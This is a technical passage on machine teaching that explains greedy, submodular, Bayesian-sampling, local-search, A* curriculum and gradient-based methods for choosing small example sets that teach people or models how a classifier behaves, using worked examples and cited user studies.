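Suppose there are six rivals, numbered 1 to 6, and three examples in the pool.

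| Example | Rivals it rules out |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 3 |
| b | 4, 5, 6 |
| c | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

Greedy selection takes c first, because c rules out four rivals and each of the others rules out only three. Rivals 3 and 6 remain. No example rules out both, so greedy selection has to add a and b. It ends up with three examples, although a and b would have been enough.

The same thing can happen with the two-bit rule "A and B". Each of the four possible examples rules out three of the six rivals ahead of the target, so the first choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks (00, no), the rivals False, A and B remain, and ruling out each one takes a different example. The program then shows all four inputs when three would have been enough.

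In both cases, a final check for superfluous examples fixes the problem. Once a and b are in the set, the program can delete c, and it can delete (00, no) for the same reason. For a monotone learner, this check takes only one run per example.

Deletion doesn't always help. Mount (2025), in *Greedy Approximation*, gives a set cover case with 32 elements, which we can read as rivals. Two examples rule out 16 rivals each and together cover all 32. The pool also contains a decoy that rules out eight rivals from each half, another that rules out four of the remaining rivals from each half, and so on. If ties are broken in favour of the decoys, greedy selection takes six of them, which rule out 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 rivals. No two decoys rule out the same rival, so none can be deleted. Better tie-breaking wouldn't solve the problem, because a small change to the construction makes each bad choice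 the only greedy one. With 1,024 rivals, the same pattern gives 11 examples when two would be enough.

### The logarithmic guarantee

Mount also proves that greedy selection can't do much worse than this. Suppose there are m rivals and the smallest teaching set has k examples.

1. At any stage, those k examples together rule out every rival still on the list. At least one of them must therefore rule out 1/k of the list or more.
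2. Greedy selection picks the example that rules out the most, so it also removes at least 1/k of the list.
3. After i steps, the number of rivals left is at most

$$m\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^i \le m\,e^{-i/k}.$$

4. Once this number falls below 1, the list must be empty. That happens as soon as i exceeds k ln m, so greedy selection needs at most k ln m + 1 examples.

If there are six rivals and the smallest set has two examples, each step removes at least half of the remaining rivals, so the list shrinks from 6 to at most 3, then at most 1, then 0. Adding one example at a time therefore uses at most three examples. In general, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover can guarantee a factor much better than ln m unless P = NP.

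The guarantee is often far too pessimistic. Take the class of rules that require each of ten features to be on, off or either, and let the target require all ten to be on. There are 59,048 rivals, and the smallest teaching set has 11 examples: the input with everything on, and ten inputs with one feature off. The formula allows greedy selection up to 121 examples. In fact it finds the optimum:

- The input with everything on rules out 58,025 rivals. Any other input rules out only 1,024, so greedy selection starts with the best possible choice.
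- The 1,023 rivals left each require some of the features to be on and ignore the rest. Turning off one feature rules out the 512 rivals that ignore it, whereas turning off two at once rules out only 256.
- The next inputs with one feature off rule out 256, 128, 64 and so on, down to 1.

A program can compute these counts with a formula, without writing out the list. Goldman and Kearns point out that the sets in a teaching problem, unlike those in set cover in general, usually have a short description even when they are very large. Without a list or a formula, the program can't carry out step 2 exactly.

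Theorists also use greedy selection to search a class for any hypothesis that is easy to teach. The program chooses the labels as well as the inputs, and in each round it adds the k labelled inputs that shrink the class the most. This approach gave the best known general bound on the size of such a teaching set, on the order of d² for a class with VC dimension d. For k = 1, *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) constructs a class on which greedy selection does badly. The class has N levels, each with roughly a thousand times as many hypotheses as the one below it. Greedy selection removes one level per round, starting from the top, and returns at least N examples, so the teaching set still grows with the logarithm of the size of the class.

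### Diminishing gains

The proof relied on a property that many other objectives share. Let g(S) be the value of a set of examples, such as the number of rivals it rules out. The function g is *submodular* if an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

$$g(S \cup \{x\}) - g(S) \ \ge\ g(T \cup \{x\}) - g(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } x \notin T.$$

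Ruling out rivals has this property because any rival that remains after T also remains after S, so adding x to S rules out at least as many rivals as adding it to T. In the six-rival case, example a rules out three rivals if it is added first, but only one more if it is added after c.

In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a general guarantee for submodular functions that start at zero and never decrease as the set grows. If the best set of k examples has a certain value, then greedy selection with ℓ examples reaches at least the fraction

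$$1 - e^{-\ell/k}$$

of it. With the same number of examples this is about 63%, with twice as many 86%, and with three times as many 95%. This form suits a designer who has a fixed budget of examples, including one who wants to teach people when to rely on a classifier. With a budget of two, greedy selection rules out five of the six rivals in the table, or 83% of what a and b achieve.

Submodularity also makes the search faster. An example's gain can't rise as the set grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. A program can skip any example whose earlier gain is lower than the best gain found so far in the current round. *Less is More* (2025), which explains image classifiers by selecting regions of an image, describes two other shortcuts from earlier work. The first is to examine only a random part of the pool in each round. The second is to divide the pool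 into groups, select greedily within each group, and then select again from the combined results.

Whether gains diminish depends on what the program measures. Suppose it measures fidelity for "A and B" instead of counting rivals, using the averaged loss and the learner that prefers simpler rules.

| Examples shown | Learner infers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | False | 1/2 |
| (01, no) | False | 1/2 |
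| (11, yes) | True | 1/2 |
| (11, yes), (01, no) | A | 1/6 |

Neither example improves fidelity by itself, but together they reduce the loss by 1/3. The other two inputs don't help by themselves either. A greedy program that measured fidelity would therefore gain nothing from any first example, and might return the empty set. Counting rivals avoids this, because each example rules out three of them before the learner's predictions improve. So a program may achieve higher fidelity by maximising something else, such as the number of rivals ruled out.

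Greedy selection has a weaker guarantee when the function is only roughly submodular. The guarantee depends on the submodularity ratio γ, which is the lowest value, across groups of examples, of the sum of their individual gains divided by their joint gain. Greedy selection with k examples reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, a bound that goes back to Das and Kempe (2011). The pair in the table has a ratio of 0, so the bound guarantees nothing.

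*KITE* (2025) measures this ratio for a method that selects examples to put in a language model's prompt. It was usually between 0.7 and 0.9, which guarantees 50% to 59% of the best value. The lowest ratio, about 0.4, guarantees only 33%. It came from a set of five examples, which is about as long as explanations for people tend to be. Greedy selection still performed well in that case, so the bound may again be pessimistic. The method in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), which selects image regions, also relies on gains diminishing approximately, although interactions between regions can break submodularity in a neural network.

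### Learners who make random errors

The counting procedure assumes that one conflicting example permanently eliminates a hypothesis. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) instead assume that a conflicting example only makes the learner less likely to believe the hypothesis. They wanted to use their algorithm, STRICT, to train workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label images.

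The learner holds one hypothesis at a time and keeps it as long as the examples agree with it. When an example disagrees, the learner jumps to a hypothesis chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$Q(h \mid S) = P(h) \prod_{x \in S:\ h \text{ is wrong on } x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha |h(x)|}}.$$

Here P(h) is the prior, and h(x) is a score whose sign gives the label and whose size gives the confidence in that label. Conflicting examples count more heavily when α is larger. If α is infinite, the learner is the same as the eliminating learner.

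For threshold rules on the ten integers, the score could be the distance from the boundary. Suppose α = 2 and the teacher shows (5, no). The rule "5 and above" is wrong by 0.5 and keeps 27% of its weight, while the rule "3 and above" is wrong by 2.5 and keeps only 0.7%. A contradicting example therefore reduces a rule's weight less when it is close to that rule's boundary, even though an eliminating learner would discard the rule either way.

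The teacher wants the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error down to some tolerance ε. Singla and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard. Greedy selection on the expected error can also choose poorly, because the gains can increase as examples are added. Suppose the learner is equally likely to believe the target or either of two rivals, each wrong on half the inputs. The expected error is 1/3. Ruling out one rival lowers it to 1/4, a gain of 1/12, and ruling out the second lowers it to 0, a gain of 1/4.

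The gains grow because the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1, so when one rival loses weight the other gains some. STRICT leaves out this rescaling and maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_h \big(P(h) - Q(h \mid S)\big)\cdot \text{err}(h),$$

where err(h) is the share of inputs on which h is wrong. In the example, ruling out either rival now gains 1/6, whichever comes first. With a noisy learner, an example might remove 73% of a rival's weight, and a second one like it would remove 73% of the remaining 27%. F is therefore submodular.

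F still has to tell the program when to stop. No correct example reduces the target's weight, so the total weight is always at least P(f). If E is the expected error before teaching, the expected error after S is therefore at most

$$\frac{E - F(S)}{P(f)}.$$

STRICT adds examples until this is no larger than ε. Singla and colleagues prove that it needs at most

$$\text{OPT}\!\left(\frac{P(f)\,\varepsilon}{2}\right) \cdot \ln \frac{1}{P(f)\,\varepsilon}$$

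examples, where OPT(·) is the smallest number that achieves the error in the brackets. With 16 equally likely hypotheses and ε = 10%, the factor is about 5. But the comparison is with the best set for an error of 0.3%, so STRICT could use more than five times the optimum for 10%.

For linear rules and a pool with enough similar images, they also prove that 8 ln²(2/ε) examples are enough. That is about 72 examples for an error of ε = 10%, so this bound doesn't guarantee a short explanation.

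They tested STRICT on 1,600 workers and three tasks: telling two invented insect species apart, telling butterflies from moths, and telling an endangered woodpecker from two common ones. To find out which rules people might have in mind for the butterflies, they asked 60 workers to label images and inferred a linear rule for each worker. For the woodpeckers, they listed simple rules using one or two of 13 visual features, which gave 339 hypotheses including the target.

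Workers taught by STRICT classified new images better than untaught workers in all three tasks (p < 0.001 for the insects and woodpeckers, p = 0.01 for the butterflies). STRICT also beat greedy selection for an eliminating learner (p = 0.05 for the insects, p = 0.002 for the woodpeckers). Its advantage over random examples was less certain (p = 0.05 for the insects, p = 0.07 for the woodpeckers). For the butterflies, Singla and colleagues report that STRICT did better than both alternatives, but they give no significance level.

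The greedy method for an eliminating learner starts with hard examples because it assumes that the learner rejects a rival hypothesis as soon as an example contradicts it. Under this assumption, a few examples rule out every rival, so the method picks the rest at random. STRICT starts with easy examples, because rival hypotheses misclassify these with high confidence, and then moves on to harder ones. In simulations, STRICT worked as well with any α from 1 to 5 as with the learner's true α.

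The target in the experiments was a simple rule, and the researchers removed the teaching images whose true label the rule got wrong. This step would be harder to justify when explaining a model such as a neural network. The equivalent would be to remove inputs on which the network departs from a simple rule, and those may be the inputs that the reader most needs to see.

### Adding a reason to each example

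A label can show a learner that a rule is wrong, but not which features to look at. Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, therefore show each image with its label and the features that determine that label. They prove that for some problems the best teacher who gives only labels is arbitrarily worse than the best teacher who also gives reasons.

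It also makes the search larger. The learner now has an attention function a, which picks out the relevant features, and a decision function d, which turns them into a label. With eight possible attention functions and nine decision functions, the learner could believe any of 72 combinations. Some wrong combinations are hard to notice because two errors can cancel and produce the right label.

Of the 72 combinations, the NOTES algorithm tracks only the 15 in which exactly one part is wrong. Eight of these pair the right attention function with a wrong decision function, and seven pair the right decision function with a wrong attention function. NOTES doesn't need to track combinations that are wrong in both parts, because the examples that discredit the parts also discredit the combination.

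Each of the 15 combinations starts with a weight based on its prior probability and the errors it would cause, and loses weight when an example contradicts it. The total weight removed is submodular, so NOTES greedily picks the example that leaves the least. Write a\* and d\* for the correct parts, and p for the product of their prior probabilities, P(a\*)P(d\*). The remaining weight is never more than the learner's expected error and never less than p times that error. The program can therefore stop once the weight is down to pε, and it needs at most

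$$\text{OPT}\!\left(\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{2}\right) \cdot \ln \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon}$$

examples. This is STRICT's bound with p in place of P(f), and if the learner already knows which features matter, the two algorithms are the same. With 72 equally likely combinations and ε = 10%, the factor is 6.6 and the comparison is with an error of 0.07%. A larger set of possible beliefs makes the guarantee weaker, even if the reasons make teaching easier.

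With simulated learners, NOTES beat STRICT and two random methods on all five image tasks. The benefit was smaller with people. Chen and colleagues assigned workers to one of three teaching methods, with about 30 in each group, and used arrows to mark one to four features in each image. NOTES never came last among the three methods on any task, but this is weak evidence that it teaches people better. In one task, people had trouble seeing the small differences in size that the arrows pointed to. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the workers' real hypotheses differed from those in the model.

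In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues explain each teaching image's label by highlighting a region of the image. They noticed that STRICT tends to select outliers, which reduce the modelled error efficiently but may not help a person classify ordinary images. Their method, EXPLAIN, therefore favours images that resemble many others and have clear highlights. About 40 people per group saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 new ones.

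| Task | Random, labels only | Random, with highlights | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Retinal scans | 51% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| Chinese characters | 47% | 59% | 52% | 46% |

On the butterflies, the images STRICT selected were no better than random ones. On the retinal scans, adding highlights to randomly chosen images raised accuracy by 12 points, so much of EXPLAIN's advantage probably comes from the highlights rather than the choice of images.

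EXPLAIN did worst on the Chinese characters. Everyone in the group saw the same sequence of images, and the fourth was a hard one that most people got wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues then replaced the neural network's features with features based on people's judgements of which characters look alike, and scored the clarity of the highlights by hand. Accuracy rose to 65%, the best result for that task. The greedy step stayed the same, so the poor result came from their assumptions about the learner.

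### Covering the data

Greedy selection can also look for representative examples without a learner model. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, a method that selects *prototypes*, which are typical of the data, and *criticisms*, which the prototypes represent badly. It adds prototypes one at a time so that the selection resembles the whole dataset as closely as possible. It measures how much the two differ using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on the similarity between their members.

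The algorithm is the same as for ruling out rivals, but the objective is different. For the integers from 1 to 10, a method that covers the data might choose 3 and 8 as prototypes. If the model's threshold moved from 6 to 9, the method would still choose them because the data would be the same, but the model would now label both "no". The integers farthest from the prototypes are 1, 5, 6 and 10, so a criticism could by chance be 5 or 6, the integers on either side of the original boundary.

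For a nearest-neighbour learner, the two aims can coincide, as they do with 3 and 8 and a threshold of 6. Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes with a nearest-neighbour classifier and found it competitive with other methods. A pilot study suggested that prototypes and criticisms help people reason about data. Neither result shows that a person could predict what a trained model will do. MMD-critic was designed for a different task, understanding complex data.

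### Recent selections for language models

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) illustrates each objective it finds in a language model's alignment with eight examples, each a prompt and a sequence of the model's responses. The program chooses them from a random sample of 100. Half the score depends on how well the examples reflect the trend to be explained, and half on how well they cover eight clusters of similar texts. Greedy selection evaluates 772 candidates, whereas there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight examples from 100.

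The paper relies on the 63% guarantee for submodular functions, which applies only to this score. A set with the highest possible score could still suggest the wrong objective to a reader, because the score doesn't account for the other objectives the reader might infer.

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) addresses the simpler mistake of ranking examples individually and showing the top few. It explains a single output by selecting items from the model's training data. The most influential items may be near-copies of each other, in which case the second adds little. In the six-rival case, a copy of c would tie with c for first place, and showing both would not rule out rivals 3 and 6. After choosing c, greedy selection would skip the copy because it rules out no further rivals.

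The paper scores a whole set by how well the gradients of the selected items can reconstruct the gradient of the output. An item's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. A score below 0 decibels means the reconstruction is worse than using no examples. The score can reveal a redundant or irrelevant selection before anyone reads it. But a person doesn't learn from gradients, so a high score only means that the set contains relevant information, not that a reader can extract it.

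## How are spaces searched that are too large to list?

Greedy selection can't undo a choice, and it may have no basis for its first choice when examples help only in combination, as they do for "A and B". Comparing whole sets avoids both problems, but a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 8.25 trillion sets of five. Several methods try only a tiny fraction of these sets and differ in how they choose the next one.

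### Sampling sets that teach well

Bayesian teaching gives every candidate set a probability of being shown:

$$P_T(S \mid f) = \frac{P_L(f \mid S)^{\alpha}\,P(S)}{\sum_{S'} P_L(f \mid S')^{\alpha}\,P(S')}.$$

Here P_L(f|S) is the probability the learner assigns to the target after seeing S. The prior P(S) lets the designer favour some sets in advance, such as short ones. The denominator, called the *normalising sum*, adds the numerators of all the candidate sets so that the probabilities total 1.

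*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses this rule with the prior but without the exponent α. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes the version with the exponent. At α = 0 the teacher ignores the learner, at α = 1 it chooses sets in proportion to how well they teach, and when α is large it almost always picks the best one. The paper's example is the concept "even numbers". If someone draws even numbers at random, {2, 2, 2} is as likely as {2, 18, 202}, but a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

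The threshold rule on the ten integers illustrates the formula. Suppose the learner first gives all eleven thresholds the same probability, then divides its belief equally among those that still fit the examples. The teacher has three candidate sets and no prior preference among them.

| Candidate set | Rules left | P_L(f\|S) | Chance of being shown, α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, no), (6, yes) | 1 | 1 | 59% | 96.9% |
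| (4, no), (6, yes) | 2 | 1/2 | 29% | 3.0% |
| (3, no), (8, yes) | 5 | 1/5 | 12% | 0.03% |

For α = 1 the normalising sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/5 = 1.7, so a program that draws from the distribution shows 5 and 6 with probability 1/1.7, or 59%, while a program that takes the single best set always shows them. If all 45 pairs of integers are candidates, the probability falls to 11%, because the other pairs, though each is worse, have more probability in total than the best one. Raising α to 5 brings the probability back up to 92%.

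Finding the most probable set doesn't require the normalising sum, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which is highest. With α = 1 and a prior proportional to 2^(−γ|S|), this set also minimises −log₂ P_L(f|S) + γ|S|, the formula from Zhu's 2013 paper. Sampling sets is still useful because it shows how effective the near-optimal explanations are. If twenty different sets teach almost equally well, the designer can pick the one that is easiest to read.

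The sum usually has too many terms to compute. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* explained an image classifier's label for a picture with four training images, two from each of two categories, such as barns and flagpoles. Each picture had about 10¹¹ candidate sets. At one millisecond per set, scoring them all would take about three years for each of the experiment's 150 pictures. The researchers instead drew 1,000 random pairs from each category and scored the million combinations. They then chose sets that led the learner model to the classifier's answer with a probability above 0.8 for the participants who were to get helpful examples. This takes much less computation than finding the best set, but it neither finds that set nor samples from the teaching distribution.

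*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) does sample from the distribution, and it never needs the sum. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the program does the following:

1. It starts with any set S.
2. It makes a small random change, such as swapping one example, to get S′.
3. It runs the learner on S′ and divides the numerator for S′ by the numerator for S.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to S′. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and stays at S if it doesn't move.
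5. It records the current set and returns to step 2.

The normalising sum cancels out of the ratio because it is the denominator of both probabilities. If the program proposes some changes more often than their reverse, the ratio needs a correction. With α = 1, a chain at (5, no), (6, yes) accepts half the proposals to move to (4, no), (6, yes) and every proposal to move back. Over a long run, a chain restricted to the three sets in the table spends 59%, 29% and 12% of its time at them.

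Each step requires one run of the learner, and for some learners even one run takes too much computation. In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) wanted to explain topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. The learner sees the words but not which topic each one came from, so calculating the learner's exact probability requires summing over every possible assignment of topics to words. Ten words and three topics give 59,049 assignments, and sixty words and twenty topics give about 10⁷⁸.

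They estimate this sum by drawing assignments at random, favouring the more plausible ones. About a thousand draws are enough to get within 5% for the sixty-word document. Pseudo-marginal sampling then allows the chain to use the estimates in place of the true values. The chain still draws from the correct distribution, provided the estimates are right on average, or wrong by the same factor on average for every set.

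For a model with three topics, documents chosen this way taught a simulated learner better than random documents did, especially when the learner saw only one or two documents. With four documents the advantage was gone, probably because four random documents tend to cover all three topics. Eaves and Shafto also searched 1,000 film synopses for the one that best taught a topic about war, and found that it was the synopsis of *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses with the highest likelihood under the model were of dramas that had nothing to do with war. Because they were choosing only one synopsis, they could score every candidate and didn't need a chain.

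Choosing several examples from a large dataset is harder. Yang and Shafto write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that the number of subsets grows explosively and that the landscape is "highly multi-modal", meaning that good sets form separate clusters with poor sets in between. A chain that takes small steps can stay in one cluster for a very long time, and its record won't show that there are others.

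Sometimes the average of many candidates is a better explanation than the best one. The barn-and-flagpole study also looked for the pixels that mattered most in each image. It covered parts of the image with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that preserved the classifier's label. In a picture of seven goldfish, the single best mask might reveal just one fish, whereas the average reveals them all. This works because the average of several masks is still a mask, so it can't be done with sets of photographs, which have no such average.

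### Local search

A chain with a very large α almost never accepts a worse set. A chain that never does is a *local search*, which keeps a single set and changes it only when the change improves it. A set of five from a pool of 1,000 has 5 × 995 = 4,975 possible swaps, and checking them all takes about as long as one greedy selection. If no swap improves the set, it is a *local optimum*, which may be far worse than the best set.

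Even tiny teaching problems can have local optima, because the learner's conclusion may stay the same through several changes to the example set and then switch suddenly. Suppose we teach "A and B" to the learner that prefers simpler rules, and minimise the number of examples plus 20 times the loss. The empty set has a total of 5. The four sets with one example have totals of 6, 6, 6 and 16, so a search that adds, drops or swaps one example at a time can't leave the empty set. The teaching set, with a total of 3, is three additions away.

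The outcome therefore depends on where the search starts. If the program always makes the best available change, eight of the sixteen possible starting sets lead to the teaching set and the other eight lead to the empty set. Five random starts would include at least one that leads to the teaching set 97% of the time. For larger problems, nobody can work out these proportions in advance, because that would require listing all the sets.

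Some studies have examined local optima in related problems. Gabel and Godehardt treat the choice of stored cases in instance-based learning as an optimisation problem, which is similar to finding a teaching set for a nearest-neighbour learner. They define local optima, measure how sharp or flat each one is, and test whether sharpness is related to how well the stored cases generalise. Flatness could matter for explanations too, since a set at a flat optimum should still teach reasonably well if the reader overlooks an example. *Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (2025) uses a local optima network, a map whose nodes are local optima and whose links show how a search can move between them. The map can be exact only if the problem is small enough to list every possible solution.

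The usual remedy is to restart the search. *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection* (2025) combines two kinds of restart. A global restart begins again from a new subset, chosen from about 40 random ones for scoring well and differing from earlier starting points. A local restart randomly replaces a few points (usually fewer than ten) in the best subset so far and continues from there.

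Another option is to start from a greedy solution and try to improve it. *ChartAct* (2026), a benchmark for chart understanding, picks 300 representative cases greedily and then tries up to 25,000 random swaps, stopping early after 5,000 failures in a row. Stopping early doesn't prove that the subset is a local optimum. If there were 700 unselected cases, there would be 210,000 possible swaps, and if only one of them improved the subset, 5,000 random tries would miss it about 98% of the time.

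Both methods score a subset directly, without training a learner on it. A teaching problem with a neural network as the learner takes much longer to search, because the network has to be trained again to test each swap. If training takes a minute, 25,000 swaps take about 17 days.

Sen, Patel and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Machine Beats Human at Sequencing Visuals for Perceptual-Fluency Practice*, when they looked for a sequence of 60 chemistry practice problems. In each problem, the learner judges whether two diagrams of different kinds represent the same molecule. There are 71 molecules for each kind of diagram, which gives 5,041 possible problems and about 10²²² possible sequences. Their learner was a small neural network tuned on data from students.

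The search started from a sequence of problems written by an expert. In each round, the program picked a random position, tried 500 random replacements for the problem there, trained the network on each new sequence, and kept the best one if it lowered the error on test problems. Each replacement had the same answer as the original, so the expert's pattern of yes and no answers never changed. The search stopped after a fixed amount of time. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting sequence was suboptimal, but it taught people better than the expert's did.

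*Enhancing generalization through an optimized sequential curriculum* uses machine teaching to choose a sequence of 10,000 words for a network that learns to read aloud. Choosing the words this way raised the network's generalisation accuracy from 51% to 59%, averaged over 100 sequences. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show how much better the best sequence would have been.

### When earlier lessons change later ones

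Someone who wants to understand several parts of a model's behaviour needs several teaching sets, and what they learn from one can shorten the next. For example, a learner who can already draw a rectangle only needs to learn to add a pole to draw a flag. But Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo, in *Optimal Teaching Curricula with Compositional Simplicity Priors* (2021), found that an earlier lesson can also make a later one longer, an effect they call *interposition*.

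Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Heuristic search of optimal machine teaching curricula*, work through both effects with line patterns on a grid. An example is a series of steps north, south, east or west, labelled according to whether the line belongs to the pattern. Each symbol takes three bits. The learner picks the shortest program that fits the examples, and its programs can call any program it has already learned in the same session. Consider three patterns:

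- Pattern *a* repeats "right, up, right, down", like the top of a castle wall.
- Pattern *b* repeats "right, right, up, right, down", so the gaps are wider.
- Pattern *c* allows any number of steps to the right, from one upwards, before each "up, right, down".

Taught from scratch, patterns *a*, *b* and *c* take 21, 24 and 24 bits. After *a*, pattern *b* takes 12 bits, because the learner can write it as "right, then *a*". But after *c*, pattern *a* takes 30 bits instead of 21. Every line that fits *a* also fits *c*, and the learner can now write *c* as a single call, so the teacher has to add a counterexample to rule out *c*.

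| Plan | Bits |
|---|---|
| Each pattern in its own session | 21 + 24 + 24 = 69 |
| *a* then *b*, with *c* in its own session | 21 + 12 + 24 = 57 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* in one session | 21 + 12 + 24 = 57 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* in one session | 24 + 36 + 30 = 90 |

The worst plan takes 58% more bits than the best. There are 13 possible plans for three patterns, 73 for four and about 59 million for ten, so a program can compare them all only when there are few patterns.

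Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo use A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of partial plans and, for each one, adds the bits already used to an estimate of the bits still needed. It always extends the plan with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete plan to have the lowest total on the list is optimal, because completing any other plan would take at least as many bits.

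The hard part is finding an estimate that is never too high. Theirs compares the length of the learner's programs. If ℓ(x) is the length of the shortest program for pattern x from scratch, and ℓ(x|B) is the length when the learner can call the programs in its library B, then

$$TS(x \mid B) \ \ge\ \frac{\ell(x \mid B)}{\ell(x)} \cdot TS(x),$$

where TS is the teaching size. With *a* in the library, the program for *b* shrinks from six instructions to two, so the bound is 24 × 2/6 = 8 bits. The true figure is 12. For the drawing patterns, the inequality holds if the teacher can teach each pattern from scratch without counterexamples.

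Suppose a plan begins with *c* and then *a* in the same session. These two lessons take 54 bits, which is less than the optimum of 57, so a search without a bound would have to extend the plan. But *b* needs at least 9.3 more bits, which puts the whole plan above 63. A\* therefore never extends it or computes the exact number of bits *b* would take.

Avoiding such calculations matters because each teaching size requires its own search. On a computing cluster, finding the size for *c* after *a* took about nine days, and one calculation with three earlier patterns took more than two months. The table shows how many teaching sizes each algorithm needed. Dijkstra's algorithm is an exact search that does not estimate the remaining path length.

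| Problem | Teaching sizes in total | Dijkstra | A\* | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three patterns | 15 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Another three patterns | 15 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Four patterns | 64 | 54 | 15 | 10 |

(For the four patterns, the paper's text gives 13 calculations for A\*, but its table gives 23.4% of 64, which is 15.) The greedy algorithm, which always adds the lesson that looks best as the next step, needed fewer calculations and found an optimal plan all three times. On these problems, the extra calculations in A\* therefore only proved that the plan was optimal. Three small problems can't show how often greedy planning would fail on larger ones.

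Multiplying the estimate by 1.5 makes A\* faster but removes the guarantee that it finds the shortest plan. It cut the work of A\* to the level of greedy search, but in two of the three problems the plan was longer than necessary, by 16% and 5%.

*Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) also uses this kind of cumulative teaching, in which each rule the machine learns becomes a building block for the next. If it has learned "parent" and "male", it can define "father" by combining them. A good order of lessons shrinks the learner's search and shortens the teacher's examples.

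### Following gradients through the learner

All these methods choose from a fixed pool. A program can also treat the inputs themselves as adjustable numbers and improve them gradually. The best-known use of this idea is *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples. Adapted to explaining a model, it works like this:

1. Start with a few inputs, either real or random, and ask the target model for its outputs.
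2. Train the learner on these examples, keeping a record of every training step.
3. Measure how much the learner's predictions differ from the target model's on other inputs.
4. Work backwards through the recorded steps to calculate how a small change to each number in each input would change this error.
5. Adjust all the inputs slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and return to step 2 with fresh outputs from the target model.

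A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a single backward pass gives the direction in which to change each of them. But every round needs a full training run, and the record of that run takes up more memory the longer the training lasts.

The method also requires a learner whose conclusions change smoothly as the examples change. A learner that picks the simplest consistent rule keeps the same conclusion under most small changes and then suddenly switches, so there is no useful gradient to follow. The labels cause a similar problem, because the target model's answer flips from no to yes at its decision boundary. The program can use the model's probabilities instead, but the reader then has to interpret examples with labels such as "62% yes".

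Zhu's 2013 paper gives a shortcut for learners that use only a few summary statistics of the data. The program first finds the ideal values of these statistics and then "unpacks" them into examples. If the learner uses only the average, for instance, and the ideal is four numbers that add up to 20, the teacher can show 5, 5, 5, 5 or 2, 4, 6, 8. The teacher can therefore choose examples that are easy to read. Mei and Zhu developed a more general gradient method, but Eaves and Shafto point out that it requires inputs that can vary continuously and a learner whose own learning problem is convex.

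Gradients tend to produce strange inputs. For example, suppose the target slope and the penalty in the ridge regression learner are both 1, and the program adjusts a single honest example to reduce the squared error, using a step size of 1. It starts at x = 1, where the inferred slope is 0.5, then moves to x = 1.5, where the slope is 0.69, and then to about 1.67, where it is 0.74. The program keeps increasing x because a larger x always brings the inferred slope closer to the target. If x is a person's height in metres, it will eventually exceed the height of any real person.

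An image offers far more room for this, because the program can change every pixel by whatever amount moves the learner's weights in the right direction. The objective doesn't reward an image for looking like anything recognisable, so the result may teach a network well and still look like coloured noise to a person.

One fix is to allow only real inputs, but the teacher may then need more examples. Suppose the largest x in the pool is 3. One example there gives a slope of 0.9. To reach 0.99, the teacher needs eleven examples at x = 3, whereas a single constructed example at x = 10 would be enough. Replacing each constructed input with the most similar real one has the same drawback and can give a worse result, because the program optimised the inputs as a group and the substitutes may not work together.

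A compromise is to use an image generator. The program adjusts the generator's input numbers instead of adjusting pixels directly, so every candidate looks like a plausible photograph. Gradients can still guide the search, since they can pass through the generator too. But the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. If the target model makes its mistakes on rare inputs that the generator never learned to produce, the explanation can't include them.

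### Which searches can certify their answer?

Of these methods, only A\* proves that its answer is optimal, and only if its estimate is never too high. If it runs out of time, the lowest total on its list is still a lower bound on the cost of any complete plan. If the estimate is multiplied by 1.5, A\* guarantees only that the plan's cost is at most 1.5 times the optimum.

A local search that has checked every swap proves only that no single swap would help. For a set of five from a pool of 1,000, those swaps cover 4,975 of the 8.25 trillion alternatives. A gradient search gives a weaker guarantee, because a gradient of zero shows only that very small changes to the inputs don't help. It proves that the answer is optimal only when the problem is convex.

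Random sampling gives a weak statistical guarantee. A million independent draws will almost certainly include a set from the best 0.001% of all candidates. But when there are 10¹¹ candidates, that top group contains a million sets, and the best of them may be much better than the one drawn. MCMC concentrates on good sets, but it offers no comparable guarantee unless the chain can be shown to have run long enough to visit all the clusters.

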